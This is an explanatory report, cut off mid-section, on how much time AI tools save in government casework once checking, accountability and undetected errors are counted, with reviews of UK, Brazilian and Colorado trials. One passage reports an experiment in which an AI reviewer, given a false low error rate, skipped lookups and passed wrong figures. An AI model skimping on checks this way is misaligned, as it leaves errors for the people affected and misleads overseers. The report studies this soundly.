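# AI in government casework: efficiency gains and the cost of oversight

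## What is routine casework, and where does AI enter it?

Casework is the part of government in which officials decide individual applications, claims, licences, complaints or inspections under general rules. A benefit office decides whether someone who has lost a job qualifies for payments. A financial regulator decides whether a firm may open for business, and a drug regulator decides whether a company may sell a medicine. Much of the work is reading and comparing documents and writing up the result. AI systems now do all of this quickly, and public agencies have begun to give their staff tools that sort, search and summarise case files and draft letters and decisions.

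### One claim, from filing to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker in the United States loses her job and files for unemployment insurance, a state-run programme that pays a weekly benefit to people who are out of work through no fault of their own. She writes that the company dismissed her, but the company writes that she quit. The details vary by state, but her file will go through roughly eight stages.

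At intake she fills in a form and uploads pay slips and letters. An AI tool can answer her questions about the form, translate it, extract the text from scanned pages and flag a missing date. The agency then triages the files, separating those that a clerk can settle at once from those that need an investigation or look like fraud. A model can do this by scoring each file. Her file contains two incompatible accounts of how the job ended, so it should go to an adjudicator, the official who settles disputed claims.

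The adjudicator then moves to fact-finding, comparing the claim with wage records, sending questions to both sides and perhaps telephoning them. A tool can match the records, draft the questions and transcribe the calls. The file may now run to dozens of pages, and someone has to summarize who claimed what, and when. A language model can write that summary in seconds. It can also draft a decision that applies the state's rule on quitting to the facts and proposes an outcome. At the decision stage, the adjudicator approves, changes or rejects the draft.

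Quality audits and appeals take place after the decision. In an audit, reviewers reopen a sample of closed files to check whether the evidence supports the outcome. An AI tool can compare far more decisions with their files than an audit team could, or pick out the decisions most likely to be wrong, but the agency still needs a random sample to estimate its overall error rate. In an appeal, the losing side can ask for a hearing, and a tool can assemble the record and search for similar rulings.

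The stage at which the tool makes a mistake matters a good deal. If the draft misquotes the rule on quitting, the adjudicator can see the misquotation and may well catch it. If the summary leaves out a text message in which the supervisor told the worker not to come back, neither the draft nor the decision will take the message into account, and an auditor who works from the summary will miss it too. A bad triage score can be worse still, because it may keep the file from reaching an adjudicator at all.

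### Four kinds of tool

"AI" covers systems that have very little in common. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five types by what they allow officials, auditors and citizens to do, for example whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result. Four types are enough for casework, since two of the five are statistical models that differ mainly in whether an expert can understand the formula.

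Fixed-rule systems are the oldest. Programmers write the rules into code, and the program learns nothing from data. The platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits in several US states, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, work this way. When they have failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy in turning it into software. People can inspect a coded rule, but thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. A rule can also be easy to understand and still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, which doesn't mention sex but may still exclude women who took maternity leave. Scholars disagree about whether such systems count as AI, but they are relevant here because many of the decisions that newer tools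 now affect already pass through them.

A statistical risk score comes from a rule that a computer has derived from past cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the sum into a probability. An auditor can read the weights to see which facts raise a score. With more complex methods, such as neural networks, even experts cannot usefully read the formula, so auditors have to run test cases and examine the results. Either sort of model can reproduce the prejudices in the records it was trained on. Amazon trained a screening model on ten years of job applications and later scrapped it because it marked down applicants who mentioned women's colleges. Deleting one rule would not have removed the bias, because no single rule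 contained it.

Language models are the tools that summarise and draft. An outside company trains one on an enormous body of text, and the agency adapts it to its own work, often using only written instructions. This makes the models easy to adopt, but the agency did not choose the training data, cannot fully inspect the model, and may be tempted to rely on the vendor's general test results instead of testing the model on its own files. New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to help business owners with local regulations without testing it enough on those regulations, and the chatbot wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model will also produce a fluent explanation of its answer on request, but that explanation may not match how the model produced the answer. An official who wants to know whether a summary is right therefore has to check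 it against the documents.

Agents are language models that can use other software to carry out several steps in a row. In the warehouse worker's case, an agent might fetch the wage record, find that it doesn't match the claim, write to the employer and update the file, all before an official opens it. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-written rules, so that it can handle complicated requests by querying public databases itself. Someone has to be able to monitor an agent and stop it while it runs, because it has already acted by the time anyone inspects its final output. Rystrøm and colleagues also write that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks. Claimants can use agents too, and if applying and appealing become nearly effortless, agencies may face many more applications and appeals.

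Writers often blur these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate their work but studied another, while 41% drew conclusions too broad for the system they studied. It is easy to make the same mistake with time savings, because measuring how fast a language model drafts letters gives almost no information about how a risk score affects a fraud team's work.

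### Assistance and full automation

A useful description of a tool has to give both its type and its role, because the type alone does not show who makes the decision. In AI assistance, a tool prepares part of the case and an official decides. In full automation, the system issues the decision without an official considering the case first. This distinction has little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that calculates a weekly benefit from wage records can run fully automatically, while an elaborate agent may only collect papers for an adjudicator. Some scholars use a finer scale, on which a system suggests a judgement, makes part of it or replaces the official's judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues object that a system that "suggests" might produce a single number or several paragraphs of prose, and that these raise quite different problems.

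The line between assistance and automation is least clear at triage. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. It runs about 250 models daily to flag suspicious billing. At 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day, investigators will never look at the great majority of claims. The models assist investigators with the claims they flag, but the lack of a flag more or less settles that nobody will check a claim for fraud, so a promise that humans make the decisions does not cover those claims. Investigators could not have read every claim before the models arrived either, and a decent model probably directs their attention better than chance or habit would.

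### Routine procedure, unequal stakes

Casework is routine when staff take the same steps, under the same rules, for each file, however serious the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken refusal could leave the warehouse worker unable to pay her rent. Other casework ends in a safety-relevant decision, meaning one where a mistake can injure people, such as approving a drug or licensing a reactor.

When a company submits the results of a drug trial, a reviewer needs a page on the patients who dropped out. Writing that page is as routine as anything in the unemployment office. A language model could produce a readable page with accurate figures, including the number of dropouts, but omit that four of them left with signs of liver damage. The official who decides what warning the label should carry may then never learn about those four patients. This is the same kind of writing error as the missing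 text message in the unemployment claim, and the tool saves about the same amount of time in both cases.

The two cases also differ in how an error might be discovered. A worker who loses her benefit knows it and can appeal. A company that wins approval for its drug has no reason to complain, and the patients who will take the drug have never seen the file. Appeals therefore correct some wrongful refusals but do very little to correct wrongful approvals, which are usually the more dangerous errors in safety-relevant work.

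Small error rates on individual steps also add up to a larger chance of error in the whole case. The US Department of Veterans Affairs reported that it decided 94% of individual issues correctly but only 83% of whole claims, according to FedTech. A claim can contain several issues, and if errors were independent, a claim with three issues at 94% accuracy each would have about an 83% chance of being fully correct. These figures cover the department's claims work in general and do not isolate the effect of its AI tools.

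### How far adoption has gone

The US government's 2025 AI inventory, compiled by the White House budget office, listed 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total. Federal auditors found that the use of generative AI, which produces text or images, increased ninefold across 11 agencies between 2023 and 2024. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 367 uses of AI, and more than 95,000 people use its internal text-generating tool.

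Each of the 3,611 entries in the inventory is one use of AI, whether it touches ten files or ten million, and many have nothing to do with deciding cases, so the total does not measure automated casework. The federal tax agency's 126 active uses last summer included casework, such as models that rank tax returns for audit, and other work, such as tools that rewrite old computer code. FedTech reports that, through staff cuts, the agency had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Large departments account for most of the uses in operation, while smaller agencies are mostly still running pilots.

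Under Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The FDA (2026), the US regulator of food, drugs and medical devices, describes SI on its website as technology "formerly known as artificial intelligence or AI". The new name does not imply greater ability, and an SI tool at a federal agency may be an ordinary language model that summarises documents.

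In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial businesses, has announced more uses of AI than it has put into practice. Its programme for 2026/27 includes an internal tool to speed up the authorisation of firms and generative AI to review documents, while keeping human decision-making at the core, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. In June, the FCA's chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the authority was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it takes in a billion rows of data a day. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), Rathi's draft speech for 22 October went further and described agents that could review cases, bring together firms' returns and intelligence,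 and flag gaps for staff. The draft gave no timetable and left hard judgements, such as those about market manipulation, to human specialists.

Workload explains much of the interest in AI. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and expects to take on the anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses. The handover needs legislation and would run from 2028 to about 2030. According to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, has described agents for supervising the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller firms and said automation should give supervisors more time for complex work.

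### Three oversight costs

How much time AI saves supervisors or adjudicators depends on how much time and money the agency must spend on checking, accountability and maintaining staff skills. Checking means comparing an AI output with its sources and correcting it. Accountability means making sure that a named official can explain and defend each decision, which includes keeping a record of what the tool produced and what the official changed. Maintaining skills means providing training and practice without the tool so that staff can still do the work unaided. These tasks affect one another, since an adjudicator who has only ever edited drafts may not notice a missing fact when checking one.

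## How is the net gain from AI assistance worked out?

An agency that times its adjudicators before and after giving them a drafting tool finds out how much faster they prepare a file. That is the gross time saving. To reach the net gain, the agency has to subtract what it spends on oversight and the cost of any extra mistakes that get into its decisions. Frey, in *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, makes the first subtraction: net productivity is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent making sure the draft can be trusted. Casework needs a few more terms, because a mistake may surface only months later, at an appeal:

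> net gain per case = unaided time
> − (assisted time + checking time + share of drafts with a caught error × correction time)
> − (extra undetected errors per case × cost of each)
> − (yearly governance cost ÷ cases per year)

The baseline is unaided time, which is how long an official takes to handle a case without the tool, including her usual self-checking. Assisted time is how long she takes to prepare the same case with the tool, before she compares its output with the file. If she finds a mistake, she also has to correct it.

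An undetected error is one that passes the check and enters the decision. The formula counts only errors beyond those officials would let through without AI. If an official lets through fewer errors with the tool than without it, the term is negative and increases the net gain. Governance costs cover testing the tool, keeping records, running audits and training staff. These costs are roughly fixed, so they matter far more to an agency with few cases.

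### An invented benefit office

Suppose, using invented figures, that an office decides 50,000 claims a year. A claim takes 60 minutes without the tool, or 25 minutes with it plus 15 minutes of checking. One in ten of the tool's drafts is wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong drafts and spend 40 minutes correcting each. Officials working without the tool miss an error in 1% of cases. Each undetected error takes 20 hours (1,200 minutes) of staff time to put right. Governance takes 2,000 hours a year.

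The headline figure is the gross saving of 35 minutes out of 60, or 58%. The first column of the table shows the net saving.

| Minutes per case | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided time | 60 | 60 |
| Assisted time | −25 | −25 |
| Checking | −15 | −15 |
| Correcting caught errors | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Extra undetected errors | −12 | −36 |
| Governance | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| **Net gain** | **2.4** | **−20.8** |

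The net gain is 2.4 minutes per case, or 4%. Checking is the largest deduction after assisted time, but undetected errors deserve the most attention. With 10% of drafts wrong and a fifth of those undetected, 2% of decisions contain an error, up from 1% before AI assistance. That extra error per hundred cases adds an average of 12 minutes per case.

In the second column, reviewers catch 60% of errors and nothing else changes. They correct fewer drafts, so measured handling time (assisted time, checking and correction together) falls from 43.2 minutes to 42.4. But undetected errors rise to 4% of decisions, so the small gain becomes a loss of 20.8 minutes per case, or more than 17,000 staff hours a year. A study that only timed the work would show a slight improvement. AI assistance breaks even when reviewers catch about 78% of errors. Time sheets don't record the catch rate, so to measure it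 the office would have to audit finished decisions, both assisted and unaided, without telling the auditors which were which.

### How a stopwatch can reward worse checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saved more time on what Lijo calls the stopwatch view. On the ledger view, which tracks each piece of work until someone uses it, that analyst only left two wrong figures for somebody else to find.

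The table uses 15 minutes of checking in both columns, which is somewhat artificial because reviewers who catch fewer errors have often spent less time looking. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. If reviewers in the invented office catch 80% of errors in 15 minutes, κ is about 9.3 minutes, and catching 60% takes 8.5 minutes. Handling time then drops to 35.9 minutes, a visible improvement, but the office loses 14.3 minutes per case.

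In this model the best checking time is κ × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *q*† is the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. This threshold equals κ divided by the difference between the cost of an undetected error and the cost of a correction, or 0.8% here. The best checking time is then about 23.5 minutes per draft. Reviewers would catch 92% of the errors and handling time would rise to 52.2 minutes, but the net gain would more than triple, to 7.8 minutes. A target for shorter handling times would therefore move the office away from its best result.

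Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. The reviewer could look up each of nine figures, and its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. When Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. By the times in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The test used one AI model and 40 drafts in each condition, so it is weak evidence about adjudicators. But the reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, which shows that the stopwatch problem can arise even when a reviewer recognises the mistakes it sees.

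Agencies often don't know how much time they lose to an undetected error. Lijo suggests calculating the break-even point, the loss per error at which the tool stops saving time overall, and letting the agency judge whether its true loss is higher or lower. In the invented office, with 80% of errors caught and governance time included, the break-even point is 1,440 minutes per error. With 60% caught, it is 507. Lijo makes the same calculation for a published experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60.0% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. The tool saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in under 47 minutes, and a benefit office could spend that long on a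 single appeal.

### OpenAI's version of the calculation

OpenAI has published a simpler calculation of this kind. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. They gave 220 of these tasks to AI models, and other experts compared the results with a professional's work without being told which was which. The researchers then estimated how long a task would take if an expert tried the model first, reviewed its output and did the task by hand whenever the output fell short:

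> expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × unaided time

The win rate is how often the graders preferred the model's work to the professional's. Experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and other professionals checked those estimates. Review took 109 minutes, based on how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than an expert and won 39% of the comparisons.

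Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the first of those two results, that the best models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, and noted that this covered only the models' running time and usage fees. When review and rework are included, GPT-5's speed advantage falls from 90 times to 1.12 times, a time saving of about 11%. An expert who kept asking for new attempts until one was good enough would be 1.39 times as fast as one working unaided. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been faster working alone, since trying it once reduced speed to 0.87 times the unaided speed and trying it repeatedly more than doubled the time. On these figures, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before trying it once saves time.

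GPT-5 is now old, and OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its much newer GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. The formula still gives an idea of how much a better model could help. A win rate of 80% would make the expert about 2.1 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, as Lijo points out, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work.

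The GDPval calculation understates the gain from AI in one respect, because it assumes that the expert starts again whenever the model's work loses the comparison, even narrowly. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and an official would probably edit such a draft rather than discard it.

In another respect, the calculation greatly overstates the gain, because it assumes that review catches every failure and so leaves out undetected errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive. Roughly 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs fell into that category. If the invented office's accounts left out undetected errors, its net gain would rise from 2.4 minutes to 14.4.

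### Is checking the bottleneck?

Several economists and computer scientists have argued this year that the scarce resource in AI-assisted work is the capacity to check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a theory of the whole economy on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because people have limited time and need experience to judge well. The gap between what machines can produce and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and firms find it profitable to use unverified work.

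In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) reaches a related conclusion by dividing human effort into specifying a task, breaking it into pieces, checking the results and correcting them. Each kind of effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better AI therefore lowers the effort per unit, but twice the work still takes twice the effort unless the AI can handle the task alone. Liang acknowledges that the lack of any middle ground between these two cases is the prediction "most likely to be wrong". This may not matter much for an agency, because casework already grows in proportion to the number of files, and an office with 50,000 files would gain a lot from reducing the effort per file.

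Suppose a new model in the invented office gets 1% of drafts wrong instead of 10%. By Lijo's formula, the best checking time falls from 23.5 minutes to about 2, and the net gain rises to roughly 33 minutes, or 55%. The share of decisions with an undetected error stays at 0.8%, because the office uses the improvement to save time rather than to reduce errors. Once fewer than 0.8% of drafts are wrong, the office can stop checking each one. To be 95% confident that the error rate is this low, it would have to audit about 370 drafts of the same kind and find no errors, which would take a large office a few weeks. For routine claims whose errors are fairly easy to reverse, checking therefore looks like a temporary bottleneck.

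The need for checking looks likely to last much longer for safety-relevant decisions. If an undetected error cost 100 times as much, the office would need more than 38,000 audits that found no errors before it could stop checking, and a reactor regulator will never see that many comparable files.

In the invented office, the adjudicator spends the 15 minutes on checking, but the 1,200 minutes fall mostly on appeals staff and other colleagues. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that poorly checked AI output regularly shifts costs onto other people, including judges, clients and administrative staff. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Their cost formula, like the first part of the one above, covers doing the task, checking it and redoing it after a caught error. But they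 give the worker and the institution different stakes in the outcome, so even a perfectly rational worker may check too little for the institution's good. In some cases a better AI makes this worse, because the worker delegates more.

Suppose the adjudicator bears only a tenth of the loss from an undetected error, 120 minutes instead of 1,200. Under Lijo's formula, her best choice is then not to check at all. Her handling time would fall to 25 minutes and a time study would show the full 58% saving, but the office would lose about 75 minutes per case.

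Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show in *Queue & AI* that when work piles up, each minute of checking delays every other waiting case, so a reviewer who wants to keep cases moving will let more drafts through unread. They also find that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review and expected rework together take less human time than doing the job by hand. Agencies are most likely to buy these tools when they have a backlog, which is also when their staff have the strongest reason to skip the check.

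### What staff minutes cannot price

The 1,200 minutes in the example cover the staff time needed to correct an error, but not the rent that the warehouse worker couldn't pay while she waited for her appeal. At an 80% catch rate, the office saves a net 2,000 hours a year and makes 500 more wrong decisions than before. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what happens to those 500 people. An agency could add minutes to account for hardship, but any figure for a patient with liver damage would be arbitrary. In safety-relevant work, it makes more sense to set a limit on undetected errors first and count the time saved only if the tool stays within it.

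The formula also uses averages, so it counts 500 unrelated mistakes the same as one mistake repeated 500 times. Officials working alone tend to make different mistakes, but a tool that misapplies the rule on quitting may do so in every claim where the employer says the worker resigned, and all of those claimants lose. A repeated error can be easier to correct, since one successful appeal may expose the whole batch. It can also last longer, because a reviewer who sees the same error every day may come to accept it as the rule. Catalini and colleagues warn that using a second AI as the checker may not help much, because the two systems can miss the same errors.

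Finally, the catch rate will not stay at its first-year level. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior tasks reduces the future supply of people who can verify the results. In the invented office, each percentage point of the catch rate changes the net gain by 1.16 minutes per case, so a decline from 80% to just under 78% would eliminate the gain.

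## How much time do AI tools save in trials?

Published results range from halving processing time at a Brazilian audit unit to saving four seconds per questionnaire at a Colorado unemployment office. The tools and tasks differ, so an average would mean very little. Much of the spread also comes from differences in how the savings were measured, so this section presents the evidence from weakest to strongest.

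An official's or vendor's claim is only as reliable as the study behind it, if there is one. Surveys are the next weakest form of evidence. Staff know their own work, but they have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and those who like the tool may overestimate the time it saves. A before-and-after comparison can use records instead of guesses, but it mixes the tool's effect with the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. Comparing staff who have the tool with colleagues who do the same work without it, in the same months, removes much of that problem if the two groups are alike. A randomised trial assigns who gets the tool, or when they get it, at random, so the groups should differ only by chance.

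### Twenty-six minutes a day

In late 2024, twelve British government organisations gave 20,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the pilot showed significant productivity gains, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

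The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff picked a band for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. That cap may understate the time saved by the heaviest users. But nobody timed any work, there was no comparison group, and only 7,115 people answered. Those people were probably keener than the rest, since only 2% of them had not used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If the people who didn't answer saved nothing, the average across all licence holders would be about 9 minutes a day.

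The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve, studied the use of its own 1,000 licences more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), 300 staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Unlike the larger survey, the evaluation counted the time spent as a loss if someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was there.

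| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

When tasks are weighted by how often people did them, the diaries show about 1,400 hours saved before the correction and about 600 after it. More than half of the reported saving therefore came from work that nobody used or that nobody would otherwise have done. The correction may discount new tasks too heavily, since a summary that nobody would have written by hand can still be useful. Even so, the corrected total is about two hours per diarist per week, or 24 minutes a day, which is close to the 26 minutes in the larger survey.

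Both sets of figures are guesses, so they could agree and still be wrong. The department also watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others. They wrote emails only 13 seconds faster, whereas the diaries imply a saving of 12 minutes per email. In Excel they took four and a half minutes longer and made more mistakes, although data analysis had one of the largest uncorrected savings in the diaries. They finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without Copilot scored 5. Eleven people are far too few to estimate an average saving, but these results cast doubt on the diary estimates.

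The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and the non-users they interviewed hadn't noticed colleagues getting more done. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, and the evaluators collected little data on it, so it is unclear whether output rose.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most state benefits in Britain, later added a proper comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without licences about eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The basic comparison gave an estimated saving of 10 minutes a day. Adjusting for grade, age, type of job and similar differences raised the estimate only to 11 or 12 minutes. Also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to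 19 minutes, the figure the department published.

The analysts reasoned that AI enthusiasts might spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, so a simple comparison would understate the benefit. That could be true, but they asked about interest in AI after participants had used Copilot for months, and the department acknowledges that this use may have affected the answers. Adjusting for something the tool may have changed can distort an estimate, so the lower figure deserves at least as much weight as the published one.

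It is also unclear how much time a user saves in a whole day. The published 19 minutes is an average of eight estimates, one for each task, ranging from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. By these estimates, someone who did all eight tasks in a day would save more than two and a half hours, but only 30% of users thought they saved more than an hour.

Australia's government-wide Copilot trial rests on similar evidence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* draws on surveys, interviews, focus groups and existing documents, with contributions from more than 2,000 participants across over 50 agencies. Those methods are good for learning what staff use a tool for and what worries them, but much less suited to measuring how much time it saves.

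All of these trials covered general office work, and casework was at most a small part of it. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres. Time saved on emails is weak evidence of how much faster an adjudicator could work through a claim.

### Two Brazilian control units

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports on two offices in Brazil's Federal District that used AI for casework. Both took their figures from the government's official case-tracking system. The first office handles disciplinary cases in the health department, where many of the staff who write legal documents trained in health professions. The average time a case spent in the office fell 18%, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024, after staff took a course and began using AI. The second office reviews contracts and spending at the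 economic development department. Its average fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, while the number of cases it processed rose from 256 to 336 and the number of technical reports from 66 to 122.

Both offices used free versions of commercial chatbots. Staff took a 20-hour course on how the models work, how to write instructions for them, and their legal and practical risks. The offices then set up assistants loaded with the relevant laws and regulations. In the disciplinary office, an employee would describe a legal question without names or case numbers, get an outline of the legal reasoning, and add the facts of the case outside the tool. A person reviewed every document before it went out.

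The tracking system records how long a case stays in the office, not how long someone works on it. The first office's caseload fell from 1,752 to 1,581, and the office produced about the same number of decisions, memoranda and adjudications per case, so its total output of those documents fell by roughly a tenth. A lighter load shortens the wait even if nobody works faster. One type of case went from 17.8 days to 0.8, a drop much too large for faster drafting to explain, so those files had presumably been sitting in a queue. Gomes multiplies the 3.26 days saved per case by the number of cases and gets 5,155 days of released capacity, enough for 352 more cases. This treats waiting days as working days. The office did send far more advisory notices to other departments, up from 28 to 214, so staff may well have gained some time, but the processing times don't measure how much.

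The second office provides stronger evidence of time savings, because it handled more files and wrote more reports while also getting faster. But several things changed there at once: Gomes joined the unit as a special adviser, and the unit adopted new document standards and formal rules for using AI. Gomes had devised the method and taught the course, and he declares that he managed both units during the periods he studied. His superior signed the second office's report, but nobody independent evaluated either office. The first office's report recorded no AI-related problems, which is weaker evidence than an audit comparing error rates before and after.

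The two cases also cannot establish the title's claim that lack of training was the main barrier. Both offices received the training and the tool together, so the study has no group that received the tool alone. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves Copilot were more satisfied with it, while the department's own training sessions made little difference. Training probably matters, but neither study measured how much time it saves.

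### The Home Office's asylum pilots

Asylum decision-makers in Britain read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and they consult government notes on conditions in the applicant's country. In 2024 the Home Office, the interior ministry, tested one AI tool that summarised the transcripts and another that found and summarised the relevant country notes. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that decision-makers with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than colleagues without it. This 32% saving implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool. The search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

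The design improves on the surveys because decision-makers logged individual cases and a comparison group did the same work over the same period. The logs cover 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without it, and 270 with the search tool and 214 without it. But people logged their own times and knew whether they had the tool, and the Home Office chose units based on their availability.

Technical specialists checked every summary before it reached a decision-maker. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The 23-minute saving applies only to summaries that passed this check, and the decision-makers' logs do not include the specialists' time. If 9% of cases save nothing, the average saving drops to about 21 minutes. A specialist who took 21 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript would cancel that saving. The ministry could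 drop the specialists in a full rollout, but decision-makers would then have to spot the bad summaries themselves, and the pilot did not test whether they can.

It is also unclear where the 23-minute saving came from. Decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to a Home Office answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The ministry designed the summary partly to help people refamiliarise themselves with a case, so it may spare them a second reading when they write the decision, which would be a genuine saving. They may also read the transcript less closely once they have a summary, in which case some of the saving comes from weaker checking. The logs don't show which of these happened. Some users said they saved little time because the summary didn't show where in the transcript its information came from.

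The Home Office reviewed the quality of a sample of decisions from each group and found that a similar proportion passed. It does not report the sample size, so readers cannot tell how large a drop in quality the review could have missed. Interviewees said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are not very reliable judges of that. The pilots did not show whether decision-makers completed more cases or whether more of their decisions failed on appeal. The Home Office said it would need a larger sample to judge value for money and recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

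The government has nonetheless used these figures to argue publicly for the tools. When a member of Parliament asked in March 2026 about the merits of using AI on asylum applications, the minister's reply, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), repeated the 2024 pilots' figures of 23 and 37 minutes.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The most rigorous of these studies took place in Colorado's unemployment insurance programme. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with the US Department of Labor and the state's labour department to build a tool that drafts the questions adjudicators send to workers and employers during fact-finding. They chose this stage after watching adjudicators work. Many adjudicators kept their own spreadsheets of questions, and would find a suitable one, paste it into the case system and rewrite it to fit the claim.

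The tool consists of two language models. The first reads the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects topics or types an instruction, and the second model drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. The researchers trained the second model on 46,000 examples based on the work of adjudicators whom managers identified as among the most experienced.

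Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims that had all begun as cases of a worker quitting. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool. The adjudicators then switched every week, working through ten claims at a time. This let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool, which matters because adjudicators differ so much from one another. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and didn't finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

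The software recorded how long each draft took. Six members of the state's quality assurance team and senior management compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They made 1,598 comparisons, some of which included the model's unedited drafts or the questionnaires Colorado had originally sent.

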